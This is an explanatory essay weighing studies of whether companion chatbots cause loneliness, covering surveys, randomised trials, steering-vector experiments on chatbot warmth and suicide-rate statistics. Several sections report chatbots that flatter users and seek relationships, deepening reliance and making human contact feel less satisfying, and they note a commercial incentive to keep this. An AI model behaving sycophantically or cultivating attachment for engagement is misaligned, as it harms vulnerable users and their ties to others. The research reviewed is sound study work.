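Suppose two people were equally content at the start, but one used Character.AI with average intensity and the other was one standard deviation above average. With an indirect link of −0.03, the heavier user's well-being would be about 0.04 points lower a year later on the seven-point scale. That is about the same as if one in four such users had answered one of the six questions one point lower. Well-being in the first survey predicted well-being in the second far more strongly, with a link of 0.75.

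The estimates were somewhat larger among the 331 people who still used chatbots, reaching −0.06 for intensity and self-disclosure. The direct links are also too uncertain to rule out a modest harmful effect. A few people could have become much worse off even if the average effect was small, as in the earlier example of additional deaths concentrated among very dependent users. But the study does not support the idea that a typical adult who uses Character.AI heavily will be much unhappier a year later.

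The abstract overstates its case when it attributes the links between chatbot use and lower well-being mainly to less time with other people. For intensity of use, time with people accounts for −0.02 of the link and −0.06 remains unexplained, so it explains only between a quarter and a third of the total. The unexplained part was no longer statistically significant, but that doesn't mean it was zero.

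The study is more informative about how use develops. About a quarter of those who returned for the follow-up (108 of 439) had stopped using the app, so many people can give it up. Those who had used it more intensively at the start were more likely to continue, and the odds nearly doubled with each standard deviation increase in intensity. Among the 331 who continued, the number who described some kind of companionship rose from 173 to 217, which supports the forum evidence that attachment can grow out of other uses. The study does not establish emotional dependence, because the researchers did not ask whether people had tried to stop and failed.

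### Three answers from the same day

The indirect links depend on comparing answers within the second survey. People reported their current chatbot use, time with others and well-being in the same questionnaire, so the researchers could not observe which had changed first.

Suppose a man loses his job ten months after the first survey. He becomes unhappy, spends his free afternoons on Character.AI, and reports less time with others because the question includes colleagues. When he is surveyed again two months later, his answers fit the displacement explanation, although losing his job caused all three changes. His answers would also fit if he had become depressed first, withdrawn from his friends and then turned to the app. The statistical model assumes that chatbot use affects contact and contact affects well-being, so a good fit can't confirm that order.

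Zhang and colleagues asked about time with people only once, so they can show that heavier users spent less time with others, but not that this time had fallen since the first survey. Some of these users may have seen few people for years. The link between time with people and well-being also comes partly from the well-being measure itself, because three of its six questions concern loneliness, belonging and support.

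The researchers tried to address the timing by simulating chatbot use at points between the two surveys, mixing each person's early and late answers in different proportions. The link between simulated use and later well-being remained negative, but it weakened as they gave more weight to the early answers. Recent use may matter more, but the link would also weaken if much of it came from events around the time of the second survey, as with the man who lost his job. The simulation can't be used to tell which explanation is right because it adds no new information about what people did during the year.

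### Who answered the second survey?

Only 37% of the original participants returned, mostly because about 60% of the original group were no longer active on Prolific, the website through which the researchers had recruited them. About nine in ten of the roughly 480 people still active there took part, which suggests that most were willing to answer. But those who had left the site may have differed from those who stayed.

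People who had used Character.AI more intensively were less likely to return for the second survey, with the odds about 37% lower for each standard deviation increase in intensity of use. People with higher well-being were also less likely to return, and single people were more likely to. Average life satisfaction was 5.0 in the first survey and 4.4 in the second, but the first average includes everyone and the second only those who came back, so some of the apparent fall is due to happier people dropping out.

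The dropouts could bias the results in either direction. If the app made some heavy users so unhappy that they stopped taking surveys on Prolific, the study would underestimate the harm. If other heavy users stopped because a new partner or a busy job left them no time, the study would overestimate it.

The researchers used a Heckman correction. They estimated how likely each person was to return, based on that person's answers to the first survey and the number of tasks the person had completed on Prolific, and then adjusted the main results for that likelihood. This helps with differences the researchers had measured, but it can't recover the answers of people who left because of something that happened after the first survey. The method also works best if the number of completed tasks affects who returns but has no separate connection with well-being or time with others. That is doubtful,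 because someone who does many online tasks may spend more time at home alone.

### Does loneliness come first?

More frequent surveys make it easier to see which change came first. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed adults four times, at four-month intervals. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 people in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia completed at least one survey, and 979 completed all four. Their average age was 40.

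In each survey, 26% to 30% of participants had used a chatbot socially during the previous four months. Social use included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking companionship, so many of these people may not have had anything like a relationship with a chatbot. Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation and used a broader measure of social connection. They then examined whether a change in chatbot use predicted a later change in loneliness, and vice versa.

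| Measure | Did it predict later chatbot use? | Did chatbot use predict it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional isolation (one question) | Yes, more isolation came before more use | Yes, more use came before more isolation |
| Social connection (broader measure) | Yes, less connection came before more use | No significant link |

The top-left result comes from Hedrih's report, and the other three come from the abstract. The abstract doesn't include the size of the links in either direction, so they could be as small as those in the Character.AI study.

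The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make people lonelier, because only the first pattern appears with both measures. Chatbots could still make people lonelier. Talking to one might leave someone feeling emotionally isolated without changing how many people they can rely on, and a stable measure of social connection may change too little in four months to reveal an effect. But a single question is a noisy measure, and a result that appears with only one of two measures is more likely to be due to chance. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and advise against drawing strong conclusions from them.

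If both patterns are real, a simple comparison of users and non-users would combine them and make the chatbot look more harmful than it was. Folk and Dunn could begin to separate them by repeating the survey.

The surveys also covered major life events, including moving home and breaking up with a partner. Social connection tended to fall after a breakup, but none of the events predicted more chatbot use, so they are less likely to explain the results. Depression that began between two surveys could still explain them, because it might increase both isolation and chatbot use.

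This appears to be the twelve-month survey that De Freitas criticised for lacking a comparison without AI. It did include many people who were not using chatbots socially, but it did not compare chatbots with another pastime. Such a comparison may matter because six in ten participants in the Gallup study often or always scrolled through online content when they felt lonely.

Many of the family lawsuits concern teenagers, but both follow-up studies covered only adults, so they can't settle whether chatbots isolate teenagers. A 15-year-old may have more contact with family and classmates than a 40-year-old who lives alone, but may also be easier to draw away from them.

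### Do chatbots displace people?

Among the students Maples and colleagues surveyed, 23% wrote that Replika had stimulated their relationships with other people, 8% wrote that it had displaced them, and 69% reported neither. These figures exclude the 30 students who credited the app with preventing a suicide attempt. Self-reports may underestimate displacement, since it is harder to notice a friendship that never formed because both people stayed at home than to remember that rehearsing an apology with Replika helped.

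In the Common Sense Media survey cited by De Freitas, a third of teenagers had chosen a chatbot over a person for a conversation about something important or serious, and 18% had used AI companions to practise social interactions. Choosing a chatbot for one conversation is displacement in a narrow sense, but it might not reduce the time a teenager spends with friends. It could still matter if the teenager told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts instead of telling a parent who would have called a doctor.

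The year-long studies don't settle whether chatbot use displaces time with friends. Zhang and colleagues found less contact among heavier users but had no earlier measure of contact. Folk and Dunn found no significant fall in social connection after people used chatbots more, but a person can feel just as connected to friends while seeing them less often. A better survey would ask the same people every few weeks how many hours they had spent with friends and with a chatbot, and what they had given up to make time for the chatbot. If Carla's chatbot hours rose before she stopped going to her climbing club, displacement would be a much better explanation than if she had left the club before downloading the app.

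Some experimental evidence suggests that using AI can reduce people's contact with others even when they don't use it for company. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT users who gave up AI assistants for two weeks saw more people in person and felt less lonely, partly because they asked others for help with tasks. Most had used AI mainly for productivity, not for late-night conversations like Carla's.

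## Randomised trials

Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. People who quit by their own choice may have just made new friends or come out of a bad spell, which could explain why they feel less lonely two weeks later. Random assignment puts roughly equal numbers of people with new friends, bad spells or a history of depression in each group, and also balances differences the researchers never thought to measure. A confounder is therefore unlikely to explain a clear difference between the groups at the end, and reverse causation is impossible because the assignment came first.

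This protection covers only the comparison that chance decided, and it weakens if many people drop out. The choice of comparison group also determines which question a trial can answer. Suppose a trial gave Carla a companion chatbot:

| What the other group does | What the trial tests |
|---|---|
| Carries on as before | Whether the chatbot changes anything |
| Plays word games for the same time | Whether a chatbot does more than another pastime |
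| Texts another student | Whether a chatbot is as good as human company |
| Uses a chatbot that behaves differently | Which behaviour matters |

The same chatbot could leave her less lonely than an empty evening would, and lonelier than an evening with a friend would.

Zhao and colleagues tested what happens when existing users stop. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the gap was 0.16 two weeks after the trial ended. Mood and general well-being did not clearly change. Participants knew which group they were in, so some may have reported what they thought the researchers expected. Dropout was higher in the one-day group (about 26%, versus 14% in the two-week group), probably because the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group less than $6. Results were similar after adjusting for dropout. Only 3.2% of the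 conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed the results for 981 people in a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Participants talked to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to discuss a personal topic each day, a non-personal one, or anything they liked.

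| Comparison | Loneliness (scale of 1 to 4) | Emotional dependence (scale of 1 to 5) | Did chance decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | −0.04 | −0.07 | Yes |
| Engaging voice instead of text | −0.03 | −0.11 | Yes |
| Personal topics instead of a free choice | +0.03 | −0.06 | Yes |
| More time per day | +0.03 | +0.10 | No |

These are coefficients from a statistical model, and the differences between assigned groups are tiny. The last row shows that people who chatted for longer also socialised less. They chose how long to chat, so, as with a survey, this result doesn't establish that chatting longer made them socialise less.

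Fang and colleagues adjusted the first three rows for daily chatting time, but the assignment itself affected that time. People averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the engaging voice. Someone who typed to ChatGPT for six minutes a day was therefore unusually keen, but the adjustment compares them with a typical user of the engaging voice. This undoes some of the balance from randomisation and could account for part of the apparent advantage of voice.

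Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across the whole trial. Because all participants used ChatGPT, Fang and colleagues could not tell whether it or something else, such as the time of year, caused the declines.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) account more fully for missing participants in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, only 981 were in the final analysis. The researchers excluded 644 for missing daily tasks and 101 for using the chatbot too little. As in the year-long survey of Character.AI users, the missing participants may include some the chatbot had upset.

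Shi and colleagues also asked participants whether they would choose to talk about personal matters with AI, a person, both or neither. In the group with personal topics, the share choosing AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2% over the month, and the share choosing a person fell from 82.6% to 72.3%. In the group with non-personal topics, neither figure changed much.

This is some of the best evidence that confiding in a chatbot makes people want to do it again. However, 31.6% of the first group and 20.2% of the second already chose AI at the start. With about 330 people in each group, chance would rarely produce a gap that large, so the exclusions may have left different kinds of people in the two groups. The researchers adjusted for starting preferences, which helps but can't fully restore the balance. They also measured only what people said they would do, not whether anyone confided less in their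 friends.

### Replika against word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play *New York Times* word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. They analysed the 155 who finished.

The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. But with fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial had a good chance of detecting only a fairly large difference, of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. It would almost certainly have missed an effect the size of the one Zhao and colleagues found.

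The groups differed on one measure, which was how much they wanted company, support or someone to talk to. The Replika group scored about half a point higher on a five-point scale after one week and again after two, but the gap had disappeared by day 21. Replika may have made people keener to see others or left them wanting something it couldn't provide, and the questions don't distinguish between the two.

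Four weeks after the trial, the researchers asked participants whether they had continued, and 65 people in each group answered. Fourteen (22%) had continued with Replika and 6 were still using it, compared with 40 (62%) who had continued with the word games and 26 who were still playing. The average person evidently does not get hooked on a companion in three weeks. But the games are a demanding comparison, since a new puzzle every day gives people a reason to return. The participants had also not sought out a companion, and the researchers had asked them not to tell Replika anything sensitive. Someone like Carla, who went looking for company at night and confided in the companion she found, could respond very differently.

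Guingrich and Graziano also compared 31 more vulnerable Replika users, such as those who were lonelier or had more mental health conditions, with the other 47. The more vulnerable users did not report a greater social impact. People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported a greater, mostly positive impact, but this perception was not randomly assigned.

### A chatbot or another person

The experiments most favourable to companions measure how people feel straight after a conversation. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) compared talking to an AI companion with talking to another person, watching YouTube videos and doing nothing. The companion reduced loneliness about as much as the person did, and more than the videos. Asking people about loneliness both before and after a chat could prompt them to report an improvement, so in a further experiment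 the researchers asked only afterwards, and still found a benefit. In another experiment, they compared the companion with a less empathetic assistant and a very basic chatbot, and concluded that the relief came mainly from feeling heard.

De Freitas and his colleagues also had people use a companion chatbot daily for a week. In a later review, De Freitas writes that the relief from loneliness recurred but did not build up from day to day, and he describes it as acute rather than lasting. The review also cites a six-week study in which college students who received a well-being companion became less lonely than students who received nothing.

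A two-week trial at the University of British Columbia gave a less favourable result. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that 296 first-semester students either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a fellow student became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot was no better than the journal at reducing loneliness.

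De Freitas points out that the paired students had met briefly face to face, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. The first objection is fair, but it also suggests why a person might help more, since a fellow first-year can become someone to have lunch with. Both sets of results can be right, because a chat can ease loneliness for an evening without changing how lonely someone is over a fortnight. The trial did not find that the chatbot made students lonelier. If it harmed them, it was by taking up time they could have spent texting one another.

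People's preferences can shift after a single short conversation. Shi and colleagues asked participants whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or with another participant, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. People rated the AI above the human only if they had initially wanted the AI. Of those who talked to the AI, 70.1% chose the AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to a person. The person was always a stranger, so the experiment can't show whether people would choose a chatbot over a close friend.

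### Turning a chatbot's warmth up and down

None of these trials shows which part of a chatbot's behaviour matters. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied one aspect of that behaviour, how much the model behaved as if it wanted a relationship with the user. Most of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, or the University of Oxford.

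A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, which pass through a series of layers. The researchers assembled about 16,000 pairs of replies to the same prompts. In each pair, one reply sought a relationship, for example by claiming personal experiences or showing a growing interest in the user, and the other was impersonal. They then trained another list of numbers, called a steering vector. Adding it at one layer makes relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it makes impersonal replies more likely. The altered model replaces its list of numbers at that layer, *h*, with *h* + λ*v*, where *v* is the steering vector. The researchers set λ to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, much as a drug trial uses several doses.

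The trial used a steered model rather than one instructed to be warm or cold, because users can undo instructions. In simulated chats where the user asked the chatbot to change its manner, models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, compared with less than a quarter of a point for the steered model.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one of the five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial randomly assigned each person a version, whether to discuss emotional topics or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. About 90% finished, and dropout did not differ between the groups. Because everyone used a chatbot on the same schedule, differences between the five versions reflect how the chatbot behaved, but the trial can't show whether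 people would have been better off without one.

The table compares the two relationship-seeking versions with the two impersonal ones. Ratings are on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging people found the chatbot | +7.4 |
| How helpful they found it | +0.2 (could be chance) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
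| Relying on it | +2.7 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health, in standard deviations | 0.00 (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health, in standard deviations | +0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) |

### Liking it less and wanting it more

At the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the impersonal ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Meanwhile, sadness at the end of each week grew, and faster among people with the relationship-seeking versions. Kirk and colleagues compare this to a pattern in addiction, where people keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

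The comparison goes further than the evidence. Sadness increased with all versions of the chatbot, mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, but people can also be sad when an evening class ends. The trial didn't require participants to show that they couldn't stop using the chatbot or that it was crowding out the rest of their lives.

The trial included one test of behaviour. The researchers told participants that the servers would be shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye, without pay for the extra time. 44% accepted. Acceptance rates did not differ clearly on average between the relationship-seeking and impersonal versions, although the moderately warm version had the highest rate. The evidence that warmth causes attachment therefore comes mainly from participants' reports of their feelings.

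Attachment, engagement and the wish for future companionship were all highest at λ = 0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 existing models. They estimated that the typical model released in 2025 behaved like theirs at about λ = 0.3, and that warmth was rising each year. A company that adjusted its chatbot to suit users' first impressions could unintentionally end up close to the setting that creates the most attachment.

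The topic of conversation mattered as much as the chatbot's manner. People who discussed emotional topics scored 8.6 points higher on reliance on the chatbot than those who discussed politics, and 7.5 points higher on wanting to seek AI companionship in future. Their emotional health was also slightly worse at the end, by 0.06 standard deviations.

The emotional conversations did not necessarily do harm. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and returned about a month later. Compared with them, people who discussed emotional topics for a month were no worse off, and those who discussed politics were slightly better off. But people were not randomly assigned to one study or the other, and the published margin of error for the political group doesn't match its estimate, so there is probably a misprint. If the result holds, discussing politics with a chatbot for a month did people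 more good than discussing emotional topics.

Memory made little difference to most outcomes. The families suing OpenAI say memory is one of the features that foster dependence, but this trial gives that claim little support, at least over four weeks.

### One extra case in 23 users

Kirk and colleagues calculated whether each person's liking for the chatbot and sadness at leaving it rose or fell over the month. For 23.0% of people, liking fell while sadness rose, which the researchers call a sign of "dependency formation".

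The 23% counts everyone whose sadness rose and whose liking fell, even by two points out of 100 and one point respectively, so it is not a rate of emotional dependence. If both measures had moved up or down at random, about a quarter of people would still have been in this category.

The difference between the groups is more informative, because people were assigned to them at random. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of an impersonal one, one more showed the pattern. Among people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking version, there was one more for every 11, compared with people who discussed politics with an impersonal version. The researchers call these figures the "number needed to harm", a term from medicine, where the harm is usually an injury or illness. In this study, it is a combination of two trends that may or may not lead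 to harm.

### When the chatbot always agrees

The steering vector also affected sycophancy. In tests before the trial, sycophantic behaviour rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest, although these settings were stronger than those used in the trial. The warmer versions in the trial were therefore probably more likely to agree with users as well as friendlier, and some of the attachment may have come from the agreement.

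Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of chatbot agreement more directly in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to discuss personal problems every other day for three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to have no chatbot conversations. The three chatbots had the same instructions on tone and style and differed only in how they responded to the user's views.

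After three weeks, people with the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations). They were also nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family, but they did not spend less time with other people. It is unknown whether their dissatisfaction would eventually lead them to see their friends less.

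In another of the team's experiments, 592 people discussed a problem with one of the chatbots and then imagined raising it with someone close to them. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to be understood, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough. That would matter if the problem were suicidal thoughts and the other person were a parent. The effects were small, and the researchers did not check whether participants went on to have those conversations.

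When 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to keep a trait that may make time with other people less satisfying.

### Why a small average can hide severe harm

The average effects in these trials are mostly small, as are the associations that Zhang and colleagues found over a year among Character.AI users. But a small average effect does not rule out severe harm to a few people.

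Kirk and colleagues found that the relationship-seeking versions made no difference to emotional health on average, but the margin of error allows for a fall of up to 0.05 standard deviations. The average would fall by that much if one user in 40 got worse by two standard deviations, roughly the distance between an average person and someone among the worst-off 2% or 3%, and nobody else changed. The trial therefore can't rule out serious deterioration in one user in 40. Even with that deterioration, the average change could be zero or positive if the chatbot helped other users a little.

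Participants also spent little time with the chatbots. Twenty ten-minute sessions total a little over three hours, about as long as Carla spent with her character in one January night. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day. By comparison, Sewell Setzer used Character.AI for ten months, and Adam Raine used ChatGPT for seven.

Trials probably include few people at high risk too. Researchers often exclude people in crisis, since it is hard to justify giving a suicidal person a chatbot designed to encourage attachment. Kirk and colleagues mention excluding people only for failing attention or engagement checks, but very unwell people may not sign up for a month of daily tasks, or may not finish them.

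### How many deaths would a trial expect?

The American Association of Suicidology reports 13.2 suicides a year per 100,000 people aged 15 to 24. At that rate, researchers would expect about 0.011 suicides in a month-long trial of 1,000 people that age, or one in about 90 such trials, even if the chatbot had no effect. The CDC estimates that 2.2 million American adults, about 0.8%, attempt suicide each year, which gives roughly 0.7 attempts per 1,000 people in a month.

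| Event | Expected in a month among 1,000 people | Expected if the chatbot doubled the rate | People needed for a one-month trial to detect the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 0.011 | 0.022 | About 4.3 million |
| Suicide attempt | 0.7 | 1.4 | About 70,000 |

The figures in the last column are for a trial in which half the people use the chatbot, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They are optimistic because they don't account for dropout or for volunteers being healthier than average.

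A trial without any deaths is almost no evidence of safety. If 1,000 people used a chatbot for a month and none of them died, that would still be statistically compatible with a death rate of up to 3 per 1,000 a month, more than 250 times the base rate. Nobody thinks the real rate is close to that high, but the reasons for thinking it is lower come from outside the trial.

Researchers running trials of a realistic size could learn more about severe harm by counting how many people in each group become much worse on a depression questionnaire. Such worsening is far more common than suicide attempts, and teams that used the same questionnaire could combine their counts. Researchers would also need to contact the people who dropped out.
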